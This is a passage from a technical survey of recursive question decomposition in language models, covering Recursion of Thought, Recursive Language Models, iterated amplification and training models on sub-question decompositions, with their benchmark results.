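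Multiplication uses TAIL. For 34 × 5, the model finds 4 × 5 and 3 × 5, then writes "TAIL 1 5 0 + 2 0 =". The answer to this sum is also the answer to the multiplication, so the first context can end as soon as it makes this call. A chain of such calls can go on indefinitely without building up a stack of unfinished contexts.

A chain of thought without recursion contains the same steps in one sequence, so it uses the same total number of tokens, apart from the THINK tokens. Recursion of Thought shortens the context the model needs at each step. While the model adds 4 and 3, for example, its context contains only "GO 4 + 3 =".

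### How Recursion of Thought is trained

Lee and Kim wrote programs that solve each kind of problem and record every correct context. For each training example, they picked one context at random from a problem's distinct contexts. The target is a copy of that context, except that the model isn't trained to write the main question, because it always receives that, and it has to write THINK wherever a sub-question's answer begins.

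| Part of the first context for 408 + 351 | Text in the context | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | GO 4 0 8 + 3 5 1 = | Nothing |
| First sub-question | GO 8 + 1 = | GO 8 + 1 = |
| Answer to it | 9 STOP | THINK |
| Second sub-question | GO 4 0 + 3 5 = | GO 4 0 + 3 5 = |
| Answer to it | 7 5 STOP | THINK |
| Final answer | 7 5 9 STOP | 7 5 9 STOP |

This example teaches the model to ask for 8 + 1 but not to work it out. It learns that 8 + 1 is 9 from another example, in which 8 + 1 is the main question. The training loss is

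L = −Σᵢ I[yᵢ₊₁ ≠ PAD] log p(yᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

Here x is the context, y is the target, and PAD fills the positions excluded from the loss, such as the main question and the rest of each sub-answer after THINK. I equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Apart from these exclusions, this is the usual next-token prediction loss.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support special tokens, so for GPT-3 the researchers used ordinary lower-case words instead. They also put a space before every digit, because GPT-3 otherwise groups digits into twos and threes, which hides a number's last digit from the model.

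### Results on arithmetic and algorithms

Lee and Kim compared Recursion of Thought with two other kinds of training on the same problems. One taught the model to give the answer directly, and the other taught it to write the whole unrecursed chain of thought. They fine-tuned Ada, the cheapest GPT-3 model, and tested it on 1,000 new problems per task. The table shows the hardest level of seven of the eight tasks. (The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit, and the matrix problem is to find the cheapest order for a series of multiplications.)

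| Task for GPT-3 | Direct answer | Recursion of Thought |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, up to 48 digits | 85.3% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction, up to 48 digits | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| Multiplication, up to 16 digits | 9.8% | 99.4% |
| Division, up to 16 digits | 12.3% | 98.9% |
| Longest common subsequence of two 24-digit lists | 83.2% | 99.8% |
| Knapsack, 6 items | 63.4% | 100% |
| Matrix multiplication order, 4 matrices | 11.0% | 99.2% |

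The table has no column for chain of thought without recursion because it wouldn't fit into GPT-3's 2,048-token window on these tasks. A second experiment, on a Transformer with only 536,000 parameters trained from scratch, included easier problems that did fit. These results are averages over eight training runs.

| Task for the small Transformer | Direct answer | Unrecursed chain of thought | Recursion of Thought |
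|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, up to 24 digits | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, up to 64 digits | 0% | Too long | 100% |
| Multiplication, up to 4 digits | 81.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication, up to 32 digits | 1.2% | Too long | 99.9% |
| Knapsack, 4 items | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Knapsack, 12 items | 43.5% | Too long | 98.8% |

With Transformers, the unrecursed chain of thought was as accurate as Recursion of Thought whenever it fit into the context window, so recursion helped only on problems whose working was too long to fit. The result was different for an LSTM, an older type of network that has trouble with long sequences. On subtraction with up to 10 digits, its accuracy rose from 44.3% with the unrecursed chain of thought to 90.8% with recursion, but at 16 digits it was only 10.1% even with recursion.

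The small Transformer learned to sort 64 three-digit numbers perfectly without decomposing the task, and it learned this faster than it learned the recursive procedure.

To save time, Lee and Kim computed these scores by testing each distinct context once, with the correct earlier answers already filled in, instead of running each problem in full. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got all of its contexts right. This shortcut is fair because the model always gives the same output for the same context. It also avoids answering the same sub-question repeatedly. Without it, finding the longest common subsequence of two 32-digit lists would take more than 10¹⁸ tokens. A recursive system can also avoid this repetition by saving each answer and reusing it.

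GPT-3's few mistakes were mostly copying errors, such as writing a repeated digit one time too many. It also sometimes miscounted digits. Asked to compare 1,069,034 with 891,506, it started comparing the first digits, although the first number has one more digit and must be larger. The procedure had no separate step for counting digits because the researchers had expected the model not to need one.

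### What held Recursion of Thought back

The method needs a correct record of every step, including where to write THINK. Lee and Kim could generate these records only because their problems have known procedures, so an ordinary program could already solve them. Most questions people ask a language model don't have such a procedure.

Prompting would avoid the need for training records, but Lee and Kim couldn't get satisfactory accuracy with it. Their problems can have hundreds or thousands of sub-questions, each needing more than 99.9% accuracy, and they concluded that prompting alone couldn't achieve this. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic, since a prompted model completed more than a million steps using MAKER's voting, although its prompt also supplied the procedure.

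The models also didn't learn to solve problems longer than those they were trained on. A model trained on 8-digit multiplication couldn't do 16-digit multiplication, even though the schoolbook procedure is the same. Lee and Kim suspected that a basic limitation of the Transformer architecture was the cause. More recent experiments, described at the end of this section, suggest that what each context contains also matters.

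### Keeping the input outside the context

Recursion of Thought handles short questions that need long working. In *Recursive Language Models* (December 2025, since revised), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used recursion for long inputs, such as a thousand documents or a large collection of code. Their method works by prompting, although they also trained two small models to use it.

The controller stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The main model, called the root model, doesn't receive the input itself. It gets only a short description, including the input's length and its first few characters, and then works in a loop:

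1. The root model writes some code, which may search the input, print part of it or cut it into pieces.
2. The code can also call a language model on any piece and save the answer in another variable.
3. The controller runs the code and shows the root model a shortened version of whatever it printed.
4. The root model writes more code based on what it has learned, until it sets a variable that holds the final answer.

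A short program can make thousands of these sub-calls, whereas an agent that writes out every sub-task in words would soon fill its context window. The code can also join the results of many calls into an answer longer than the context window.

The loop as a whole is iterative decomposition because each round of code depends on earlier results. Within a round, though, the code may ask the same question about every piece without waiting for any answers, much like DecomP's foreach operator.

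### Separating the effect of sub-calls

Zhang and colleagues tested versions with different recursion depths. At depth 0, the root model can run code on the input but can't call another model. At depth 1, its code can call an ordinary language model. At depth 2, the model it calls can also run code and make sub-calls, and depth 3 adds one more level.

They used GPT-5 as the root model, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls, on four tasks:

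- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of code.
- Their version of BrowseComp-Plus supplies 1,000 documents with each of 150 questions.
- OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of the input and combine the results.
- OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly every pair of lines, and uses F1 as its score.

Inputs to the first two can exceed GPT-5's 272,000-token window. In the table, the CodeAct agent can run code and make sub-calls but has the input in its context. The compaction agent summarizes its context whenever the window fills up. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that here receives the input in a file.

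| Method with GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive Language Model, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
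| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Most of the gain on the two longest tasks came from keeping the input outside the context. Without sub-calls (depth 0), the score rose from 24 to 58 on CodeQA and from 0 to 88 on BrowseComp-Plus. Sub-calls at depth 1 added only about four more points on CodeQA and three on BrowseComp-Plus.

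Sub-calls mattered more when the model had to understand every line. On OOLONG, depth 0 scored eight points lower than GPT-5 alone, and depth 1 scored 20 points higher than depth 0. Code can count lines and look for keywords, but it can't reliably tell what kind of question a line contains, so without sub-calls the model has to rely on crude rules. On OOLONG-Pairs, running code on the stored input raised the score from almost nothing to 43.9, and adding sub-calls raised it to 58.0.

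CodeAct provides a second check because it has both code and sub-calls. It scored much lower than the depth-1 system on all four tasks, including the two whose inputs fit in the context window, so sub-calls alone don't explain the results.

The test sets are small, with 50 tasks in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs. The large differences are convincing, but a change of two or three points between depths could easily be due to chance.

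The average cost was similar to that of other methods, but the cost varied a lot between runs. The median run cost less than a single call to GPT-5 with the whole input, but a few runs in which the model had difficulty finding an answer raised the average above the cost of that call.

### When recursion didn't help

The recursive method didn't score highest on every benchmark. OpenCode had the best score on BrowseComp-Plus, 94.0 compared with 92.0 for the recursive method, which suggests that finding a few facts in a large collection depends more on good search than on recursion. On CodeQA, a recursion depth of 3 was no better than a depth of 0.

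Deeper recursion also depended on the model. With Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, the scores were as follows.

| Depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus improved with recursion depth, but scores on CodeQA fell steadily and those on OOLONG dropped sharply after depth 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes in the code. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and with deeper recursion the models it called made them too. Without an extra warning in its prompt, Qwen3-Coder also made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks.

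Another test used LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent parts. The inputs aren't what makes these problems hard, so the test is closer to what Recursion of Thought was designed for. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 alone, as a Recursive Language Model at depth 1, and then with hints about how to break up the problems.

| GPT-5.2 | Math | Computer science | Chemistry | Logic | Chess | Overall |
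|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 26.0% | 40.4% | 37.0% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| Recursive, no hints | 5.6% | 11.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 50.6% |
| Recursive, with hints | 32.0% | 46.0% | 52.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 65.6% |

Without hints, the method raised the overall score but did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone in math and computer science. With hints, it did better than GPT-5.2 alone in both. As with GSM8K and least-to-most prompting, the model could do many of the steps but had trouble finding the right ones. The large gains in logic and chess may owe more to running code than to recursion, but the test didn't include a depth-0 version that could separate the two effects.

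*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction, also found that recursion can help or harm. At depth 1, DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy on OOLONG rose from 0% to 42.1%. But on S-NIAH, a simple test of finding one phrase or number in a long text, recursion lowered its accuracy from 100% to 70%, and the time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Recursion also worsened the results of Kimi K2, which already handles long contexts well. At depth 2, the models made endless sub-calls, broke the required format and made up facts.

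Each condition had one run of 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The reproduction recommends against deeper recursion for practical use, but GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs kept rising up to depth 3. Differences in the models and tasks probably explain this. An extra level of recursion is useful only if the model can write working code and avoid unnecessary calls.

### What recursion makes possible in theory

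In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (March 2026), Yang, Srebro and Li asked how much a model with a limited context could compute if it could call itself. Their recursive model is a simplified relative of Recursion of Thought. It can make a call, which opens a new context for a sub-question, or return an answer to the context that made the call. While the model works in one context, the other unfinished contexts are stored outside its view.

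Let S be the length of the longest context the model uses at any one time. S must be at least the length of the input. The paper's main theorems compare three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it can solve with contexts of length about S |
|---|---|
| One context, with an ordinary chain of thought | Any problem that takes about S steps, and none that needs much more than S² |
| Calls nested to a fixed depth | Any problem that needs about S units of memory |
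| Calls nested to any depth | Any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps |

The O in the last row allows for a constant multiple of S. Even so, the number of possible steps grows exponentially with the length of the context. A model without recursion would need an exponentially longer context to solve the same problems.

The proof relies on breaking a long computation into questions about single steps. To find what a memory cell contains at step t, the model can ask a few questions about step t − 1, then answer each by asking about step t − 2, and so on back to the start. Each context needs to hold only the input, a step number, a memory position and a few short answers. The numbers take up little room, since even step one million has only seven digits.

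Recursion to a fixed depth is much less powerful. It is no better than summarizing a single context whenever it fills up, which Yang, Srebro and Li prove is the best any single-context method can do. They also prove that a more elaborate controller, with several agents and tools, can't do better than their simple model with the same context length and depth, as long as the tools aren't too powerful.

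These theorems show what is possible for a model that never makes a mistake. They also don't account for some large computational requirements. The nesting may have to be as deep as the computation is long, and the system has to store all the unfinished contexts. Without saved answers, the model may also have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

The theory predicts benchmark scores poorly. It ranks depth-1 recursion and summarizing equally, but on OOLONG-Pairs the depth-1 system scored 58.0 and the compaction agent scored 0.1. In practice, summaries lose details. The theory also assumes that the input fits in the context, so it doesn't cover the main advantage of Recursive Language Models on very long inputs.

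### Experiments with call and return

Yang, Srebro and Li also trained two models to use these calls. The first, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, learned to solve logic puzzles by backtracking. In each puzzle, the model must decide whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions. It sets one value and calls itself on the simpler puzzle that remains. If that fails, it tries the opposite value.

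The model got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, with 100 puzzles in each group. Its training included no hard puzzles. The best of the larger models in the comparison, which were prompted but not trained on the task, got 52.9% of hard puzzles right, and guessing would get 50%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion, because only the trained model had learned a backtracking procedure.

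In the second, fairer experiment, three small Transformers of the same size learned to decide which player could force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. They trained on the same solutions, written in different formats. One used a chain of thought, one used recursion, and the third used PENCIL, which works in a single context but erases steps it no longer needs. The score is the share of positions for which the model reproduced the whole search correctly.

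| Format | Searches of familiar length | Longer searches than in training | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 tokens |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 tokens |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 tokens |

Recursion was better even on searches of familiar length, unlike in Lee and Kim's Transformer experiments. All three models named the right result on these searches at least 96% of the time, but the gap widened when the researchers also required a valid proof. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy then fell from 96.9% to 81.6%, and the recursive model's from 99.2% to 96.9%.

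### Solving longer problems than in training

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, looked for the reason by studying whether a model learns a better rule when it can't see anything outside the current sub-question. Despite the similar name, their models use call and return, not the code-based method of Zhang and colleagues.

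Two identical Transformers were trained on the same worked solutions to nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One Transformer received each solution as a single chain of thought, while the other received only the context of the current sub-question.

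On new problems like those in training, recursion had only a small advantage. The recursive model needed fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought model caught up once it had enough. The theory in the paper explains why. Suppose a rule takes k bits to describe and fits m random training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on similar problems is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

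A chain-of-thought model can copy the recursive rule by ignoring everything outside the current sub-question. Describing this behavior takes only a constant factor more bits, so the limit on the model's error rate changes little.

Longer problems gave a very different result. All the training solutions were shorter than 595 tokens.

| Length of the test solution, compared with the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
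|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The answer is a single digit, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Yang, Li and colleagues argue that the chain-of-thought model had learned shortcuts, simpler rules that happen to work on the training problems. To test this, they built training sets in which a value from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer. On test problems where the two values differed, the chain-of-thought model still gave the deep value 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the deep value, got 87.3% right.

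Five other shortcuts produced similar failures. These tests show that a model can learn the wrong rule from a full chain of thought, but not how often this happens with ordinary training data, because the researchers planted the shortcuts.

The paper also proves that once a recursive model has learned to answer a sub-question, it will answer it the same way inside any larger problem, because the sub-question's context is identical. The guarantee doesn't cover sub-questions that are new to the model.

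This limit probably helps explain why Recursion of Thought failed on longer multiplications. It isolates each sub-question in much the same way, but a 16-digit multiplication starts with numbers longer than any in 8-digit training, and many of its sub-questions contain long numbers too. In the expression task, every value is a single digit, so even a long calculation consists mostly of sub-questions like those in training. The recursive model's accuracy dropped most in the longest group, where some individual contexts were also longer than any in training.

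Recursion therefore seems to extend a model's range most reliably when the sub-questions stay small as the problem grows. Even small sub-questions may not be enough, because the recursive model reproduced only 38.5% of the longer Go searches although the board stayed the same size. DecomP's list reversal used longer inputs than its examples, but the call that received a ten-word list only had to split it in half and join the results, which the model had largely learned to do before it saw the prompt.

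## Training models on decompositions

Recursion of Thought trained models on perfect records of every step, which a program can generate for arithmetic but not for most questions. For those other questions, researchers need another source of training examples, and the right source depends on what they want the model to learn. They may want it to ask better sub-questions, to answer them more accurately, or to answer the whole question in one pass, with decomposition used only to produce the training data.

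### Synthetic questions from Wikipedia tables

Dua and colleagues chose their 300 annotated DROP questions so that most of the training set had a close match among them. But 300 examples weren't enough for a dataset as varied as DROP, so they also wrote a program that generates questions from tables in English Wikipedia. It uses templates to turn a table's rows into a passage and its column headings into questions. The program builds every question from ten known operations, such as counting, filtering and subtracting, so it can also output the correct sub-questions and answers.

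One table lists a soccer club's cup matches, with "A" for away and "H" for home. The question about which venue had the most opponents becomes:

| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are all the venues? | A; H |
| What are opponents when venue was A? | Walsall; Oxford United; Portsmouth |
| count(Walsall; Oxford United; Portsmouth) | 3 |
| What are opponents when venue was H? | Liverpool; Sheffield Wed. |
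| count(Liverpool; Sheffield Wed.) | 2 |
| top(1, 2;3) | 3 |
| Which venue has 3 opponents? | A |

The program produced about 141,000 questions. Splitting them into single steps gave 525,000 examples of what to ask next and 257,000 examples of how to answer a simple question. Dua and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune a version of T5, a Google model much smaller than GPT-J. One model learned both tasks, and special tokens indicated which one it should do.

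Contrastive training was added after two passes through the data. In addition to the good sub-questions used in ordinary training, it shows the model up to three bad ones at each step. It raises the probability of a sub-question that leads to the correct sub-answer and lowers the probability of those that don't.

Most of the fine-tuned system's accuracy came from the synthetic data. The system scored 49.8 F1 on DROP without any DROP training examples, and the 300 annotated questions raised this to only 51.3. The synthetic data was much less useful in prompts, where it raised GPT-J's score from 30.8 to 31.9, probably because each prompt had room for only six examples. Someone also has to write a generator for the data, and Dua and colleagues note that theirs couldn't produce questions that need common sense or causal reasoning.

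### Which part to train

As described earlier, fine-tuning only the answering model helped far more than fine-tuning only the decomposer. Fine-tuning both helped most.

| F1 on DROP | Prompted answering | Fine-tuned answering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted decomposer | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| Fine-tuned decomposer | 31.4 | 51.3 |

Answering was therefore the bottleneck. The better decomposer was worth only 0.6 points until the answering improved, and 11 points afterward.

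The size of the gains is less certain. The 51.3 matches the score of the system trained on both the synthetic data and the 300 annotated questions, while the 30.8 comes from prompts without synthetic examples. Fine-tuning also meant switching from GPT-J to T5. Some of the difference may come from the extra data or the change of model.

Newer models answer short questions much better than older ones, so decomposition can become the bottleneck. When Zhang and colleagues trained RLM-Qwen3-8B, a small Recursive Language Model, they trained only the root model. They reasoned that a sub-call is an ordinary request, but that the root model has to learn to write code that explores a stored input and to decide when to make sub-calls.

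They ran the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B as the root model on 750 long-document tasks, three times each, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. They discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072 of the 2,250. Each turn became a training example, with the history so far as the input and the root model's next output as the target. The large model often confused the command for returning a piece of text with the one for returning a variable. Correcting these mistakes automatically before training made the small model much better.

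Training took the equivalent of 48 hours on one H100 chip. In the same loop, the trained model outperformed the original Qwen3-8B by a median of 28% across four benchmarks unrelated to its training tasks, and it ran more than three times as fast. However, the filtering did not check the quality of the sub-questions, so a run with poor ones could still become training data if it lasted more than one turn and its answer earned any credit.

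### Learning from the final answer

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt's reward Rₖ with the average for the same question:

Aₖ = Rₖ − (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one of four attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others each get −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

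Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Dep-Search's model to decide when to split a question, when to search and when to consult its stored facts. The reward is the exact match or F1 score of the final answer, minus a penalty for each search or decomposition beyond a set limit. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the best limits were ten searches and eight decompositions, and tighter limits lowered the score. The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.2 to 8.2 searches and 1.8 to 3.4 decompositions per question across the multi-hop datasets, so the penalties probably affect only unusually long attempts.

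Dep-Search averaged 49.8 across seven datasets, compared with 38.2 for Search-R1, a 2025 system that also learns from the final answer how to search. Dep-Search also has a memory and a record of dependencies, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

The same approach works without text passages. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to ask and answer sub-questions about an image from a reward that requires both the right format and the right answer. The model determines how many sub-questions to ask, but it writes everything in one response, so the method is still single-pass prompting.

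### Rewarding the sub-questions

A reward for the final answer gives every step in an attempt the same credit, even if one step was useless. Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, added rewards for the sub-questions themselves. All of them measure similarity in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text:

- Answerability is the average similarity between a sub-question and the top three documents that a search for it returns.
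- Coverage is the similarity between the original question and the average of its sub-questions.
- Splitting rewards each sub-question for resembling the original question but not the other sub-questions.

Coverage and splitting together make up the decomposition reward. If E is 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise, the total reward is

r = E + β(1 − E) × (answerability + decomposition) / 2

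plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The weight β sets how much the extra rewards count.

When the answer is correct, 1 − E is zero and the extra rewards disappear. SubSearch can therefore give a failed attempt some credit for sensible sub-questions, but it can't penalize a correct answer that followed bad sub-questions, a weakness Petcu and colleagues criticize in earlier systems. The formula does help when every attempt fails, because the attempts no longer all earn the same reward.

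Similarity is also a rough measure of search quality. The page about Lost Gravity closely matches a question about the country where it was made, but doesn't name the country.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, exact match was 6.5 points higher than Search-R1's on HotpotQA, 7.7 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.5 points higher on MuSiQue. Part of this gain came from a prompt that encourages the model to split questions, which helped even without the extra rewards. The MuSiQue score was still only about 10%. StepSearch, also trained with reinforcement learning, reached 18.1% after training on MuSiQue itself, so the choice of training questions may matter at least as much as the reward.

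### Training on short tasks for use on long ones

Training on long tasks takes a lot of compute because each attempt may involve many model calls. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested whether training on short versions is enough. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on six kinds of task, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In one condition the model received the whole input in its context, and in another it was the root of a Recursive Language Model.

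The model with the full input in its context often scored higher on the short training tasks, but much of that improvement didn't carry over to the long ones. The recursive system learned more slowly, but its scores on long tasks rose along with its scores on short ones. A longer input mostly meant more sub-calls of a familiar size. Similarly, in the experiment with nested expressions, isolating each sub-question helped a model solve longer problems.

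An agent that could run code but not make sub-calls also did well when one program could solve both the short and long versions of a task. The recursive system did better on OOLONG, where the model has to understand each line.

The learned strategy also carried over to other subjects. After training to find texts with a similar writing style, the recursive system got better at finding similar math problems.

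For more complicated tasks, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained the root model in simplified environments with fake tools and sub-calls, which avoids the cost of running the real ones. The resulting model, RLM-27B, did 26.9% better on average than the original Qwen3.8-27B on eight difficult benchmarks and used about half as many tokens. Both models worked in the same loop, so the gain comes from the training.

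### Iterated amplification

These systems still have to decompose each question when someone uses them. The alternative is to decompose questions during training and teach the model to answer them directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed this, under the name iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), four years before successive prompting. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a transit system.

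In iterated amplification, an expert H splits a question into sub-questions, several copies of the model X answer them, and H combines the answers. This combined system is called Amplify^H(X). X then learns to give the combined system's answer by itself, which makes it a more useful assistant for harder questions.

One of their test tasks uses a rule σ that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number. The question is where a number ends up after k applications of the rule. For an even number of applications,

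σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find the result of 32 applications, H asks X for the result of 16, then asks for the result of 16 more applications to that number. This is iterative decomposition because the second sub-question contains the first answer. Once X can answer questions about 32 applications directly, H can use X to answer questions about 64 or nearly 64.

Four processes run at the same time:

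1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every sub-question and answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly from the questions.

At first X answers at random, so it learns only what H can work out without help. In the experiments, H could look up basic facts, such as the result of applying σ once.

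X learned all five test tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while Christiano and colleagues needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H per task, because H′ had to learn only how to split questions and combine answers. Training X took about twice as much computation per question as training the other model.

In these experiments H was a program, so they don't show whether people can decompose difficult real-world tasks. The training questions also have to include every kind of sub-question that H might ask, or X won't learn to answer them.

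### Turning sub-answers into training labels

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen et al., 2026) tests a similar method on current language models. The model answers the sub-questions of a harder question, and its final answer becomes the training label for that question. After training on many of these labels, the model moves on to questions with more steps.

One MuSiQue question is "When did the state where Michael Schwerner died become a right to work state?" Given the dataset's own sub-questions, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered "Mississippi" for the place of death and then "1954" for the year. The training example pairs the original question and its passages with "1954" and omits the sub-questions. Filters check that each answer is short and appears in the passages or the question, but nobody checks whether it is correct.

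The researchers first trained models of three sizes on 1,024 single-hop questions with correct answers. They then ran three rounds of 512 questions each, with two, three and four hops. For comparison, other copies of the models labeled the same questions by answering them directly.

| First-round labels that were correct | From sub-questions | From direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 44.8% | 28.9% |
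| 4 billion | 60.5% | 44.5% |
| 9 billion | 65.2% | 53.2% |

After all three rounds, the models that learned from sub-questions scored 11 to 17 points higher than those that learned from their own direct answers. Judging by the figures, training on direct answers made the largest model slightly worse.

The gains were larger when the model wrote Bash pipelines, which are series of text-processing commands. In the first round, joining the model's answers for single commands produced correct labels 91% of the time, compared with 8% when the model wrote the whole pipeline at once. The trained model got 83% to 94% of pipelines right, depending on length. This range includes pipelines of five and six commands, although the model had trained only on pipelines of up to four.

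### How the labels go wrong

A label can be wrong because of a wrong sub-answer or because correct sub-answers don't combine into the right answer. Let ε be the share of labels with at least one wrong sub-answer, and ξ the share that would be wrong even if every sub-answer were correct. Shin and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels is at most ε + ξ. If this sum is smaller than the model's error rate when it answers the same questions directly, the labels from sub-questions are more accurate.

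Unlike pⁿ, this limit holds even when errors aren't independent. With ten sub-questions, each answered correctly 90% of the time, pⁿ gives 35% correct labels. If any wrong sub-answer makes the label wrong, the real figure could be as high as 90%, when all the errors fall on the same questions, or as low as 0%, when each error falls on a different question.

Wrong sub-answers did the most damage when the starting model was weak. In one test, small Transformers learned to find routes through a chain of connected rooms. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

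Correct sub-answers can produce a wrong label, as happened with addition. The system split long numbers into blocks, added each pair of blocks and joined the results. This fails when a digit must be carried from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405. Average accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits was 33.5% with these wrong labels in the training data and 93.7% without them. The model trained without them still learned to carry digits between blocks, probably because it had seen carrying within blocks.

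Removing bad labels can also remove the only examples of something the model needs to learn. Another task was to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the longest run in either part is four. The filter discards such cases, so no label contains a run longer than those in the original strings. Accuracy fell almost to zero when a run across the join was three digits longer than the longest run in either part. In the Bash experiment, average accuracy fell from 88% to 46% on pipelines made entirely of commands that the model had practiced only individually.

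Imperfect labels can still prepare a model for reinforcement learning. On a task with five string operations in a row, a small Transformer never found a correct answer by trial and error, so GRPO had nothing to reward. After brief training on labels from sub-questions, with only 77% of the labels correct, the model reached 19.2% accuracy with GRPO. A model without this preparation stayed at zero, even with twice as much generated text.

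### Decomposing during training or at the time of use

Shin and colleagues also checked whether the extra training was better than giving the original model the sub-questions at test time.

| Accuracy | Original model, direct | Original model with sub-questions | Trained model, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, 2 hops, 2 billion parameters | 22.4% | 50.5% | 33.8% |
| MuSiQue, 4 hops, 2 billion parameters | 21.4% | 36.8% | 30.4% |
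| MuSiQue, 2 hops, 9 billion parameters | 43.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| MuSiQue, 4 hops, 9 billion parameters | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Bash, 2 to 6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| Addition, 8 to 23 digits | 0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |

Decomposing at test time was usually more accurate when the sub-answers could be combined correctly. Training was more accurate on addition, where joining the blocks often gives the wrong sum, and, with the larger models, on four-hop questions, where errors could build up over more steps.

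The middle column is a generous estimate of what decomposition can do in practice, because the model was given correct sub-questions instead of writing its own. The trained model needs no sub-questions and answers in one call. Someone still has to supply the decompositions for training, and Shin and colleagues leave open how a system could find reliable ones by itself.

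## Accuracy compared with single-pass prompting

The apparent benefit of decomposition depends heavily on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved 17% of GSM8K's math problems with direct prompting, 61% with an ordinary chain of thought, and 62% with least-to-most prompting. Almost all of the 45-point gain over direct prompting came from letting the model write out its reasoning, which doesn't require sub-questions.

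### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Direct prompting is often a weak baseline, and chain of thought is usually a stronger one. On DROP's football questions, however, GPT-3 scored 62.7% with direct prompting and only 59.6% with a chain of thought, so reporting both baselines is safest.

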